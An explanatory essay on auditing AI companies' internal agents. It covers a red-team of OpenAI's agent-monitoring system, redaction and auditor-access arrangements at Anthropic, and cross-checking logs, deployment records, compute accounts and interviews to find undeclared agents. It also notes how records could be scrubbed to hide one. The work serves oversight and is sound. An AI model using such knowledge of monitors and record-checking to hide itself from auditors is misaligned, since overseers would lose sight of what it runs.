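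Testing a running system can reveal things that documents don't. For example, a company's description of its monitoring is unlikely to include a weakness that the company has not found. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents. They found vulnerabilities in the version that existed up to July 21, 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected production, and that METR has not verified this.

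### Reasons to limit access

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything an evaluator sees. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. It described the redactions in METR's assessment as removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a safety argument as well as a commercial one, since publishing a method for faster AI research would let every other developer speed up too.

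Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but found them acceptable if the alternative was no report, and he suggested that Congress read the full version.

Auditing a company's internal records also creates risks. A model service's logs can hold the same private information as the prompts that a monitor copies. Giving an auditor broad access creates another account that an attacker could steal. Removing a few lines from a repository can't always protect a company's most valuable methods, because they may be visible throughout its training code.

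These are strong reasons for keeping information from the public, but weaker ones for keeping it from an auditor bound to secrecy. The auditor could inspect the records on the company's premises, on a machine without an internet connection, and take away only the findings. To look for undeclared agents, the auditor mostly needs to know which program called which model and when, so the company could remove the conversation text first and restore it for the few calls that need a closer look.

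Anthropic moved some way towards this in October 2026, when it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms. Six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, and it can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

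Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The daily access is similar, but METR lacks the examiners' legal power. METR is there by agreement, whereas a bank can't send its examiners away if it dislikes their findings.

### Checking one record against another

An auditor who suspects that a company's list of agents is incomplete needs a second record, which the company created for another purpose, to find the missing ones. Five kinds of evidence are worth requesting.

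| Evidence | What it can show | How to notice an omission |
|---|---|---|
| Code repositories | Which agents developers have written, and with which tools | Deployment records name a program whose repository the auditor never received |
| Deployment records | Which programs the company has started, when, and from which version of the code | The model service has a caller that no deployment record mentions |
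| Model-service logs | Which programs called a model, how often, and perhaps which tools they used | The servers processed more text than the logged requests account for |
| Compute accounts | Which team used which accelerators, and for how long | The accelerators were busy for more hours than the declared work explains |
| Staff interviews | What people use agents for, including agents outside the official systems | Someone describes an agent that is missing from the inventory and the logs |

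Suppose an AI developer declares 40 internal agents. The auditor chooses a day in the previous month without warning and asks for that day's model-service log. The log lists 46 programs that sent requests containing tool calls. Forty match the inventory, four are test copies of a declared agent, and one is a chat tool that only searches documents. The last program has no inventory entry, but its deployment record lists a repository that the company left off its list, and the compute accounts show which team pays for the program. The auditor can now read the code and talk to the team.

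The omission may be innocent, perhaps because the team thought of the agent as a script or started it after someone compiled the inventory. Either way, the auditor has found it without a scanner that recognises the company's private libraries. The model service is the useful place to look because every program that uses the company's own model should have to go through it.

Someone at the company could remove the agent's requests from the log before giving it to the auditor. To check for this, the auditor could compare the log with the servers' own counters. If the servers generated 9.2 billion tokens that day and the logged requests add up to 8.9 billion, 300 million tokens are missing from the log. Failed requests and routine tests might explain some of the gap, but the company should be able to identify them.

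Records of compute use can reveal a large hidden project in the same way. A company with 10,000 accelerators has 7.2 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month. If declared work, maintenance and idle time come to 7.1 million, the remaining 100,000 hours equal about 139 accelerators running all month. A single hidden agent is far harder to notice, because even if it kept one accelerator busy all month, it would use 720 hours, or 0.01% of the total, and ordinary bookkeeping errors could be larger than that.

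Interviews can reveal agents that have left no record, such as one that an employee runs on a personal laptop. But their chance of success depends on how many employees know about the agent and who chooses the interviewees. If five of 500 employees know about it, fifteen randomly chosen interviewees have about a 14% chance of including at least one of them. If 50 know, the chance is about 80%. If the company chooses the interviewees, it could reduce the chance to zero in both cases by picking only people who don't know about the agent.

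Auditors also need to check what staff say against the records. Brinsa reports that in informal polls at Anthropic, staff said on average that the best internal model sped up their own work roughly twelvefold. METR estimated that the company's overall progress had sped up about twofold. The two numbers measure different things, so the staff weren't necessarily wrong, but an auditor with only the interviews could have formed a very different picture of what the agents were achieving.

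All five kinds of evidence come from the same company, and someone with enough authority could remove an agent from all of them, leaving the auditor with records that agree. Records held by others, such as a cloud provider's invoices, an electricity bill or a chip supplier's delivery notes, are harder to change, but they can reveal only large amounts of unexplained computing. For a small agent, the main obstacle to a cover-up is the number of people who would have to keep quiet, including engineers, finance staff and the agent's own users.

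SB 53 protects some of those people if they report a serious danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. These protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an accountant who noticed 100,000 unexplained accelerator-hours would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.
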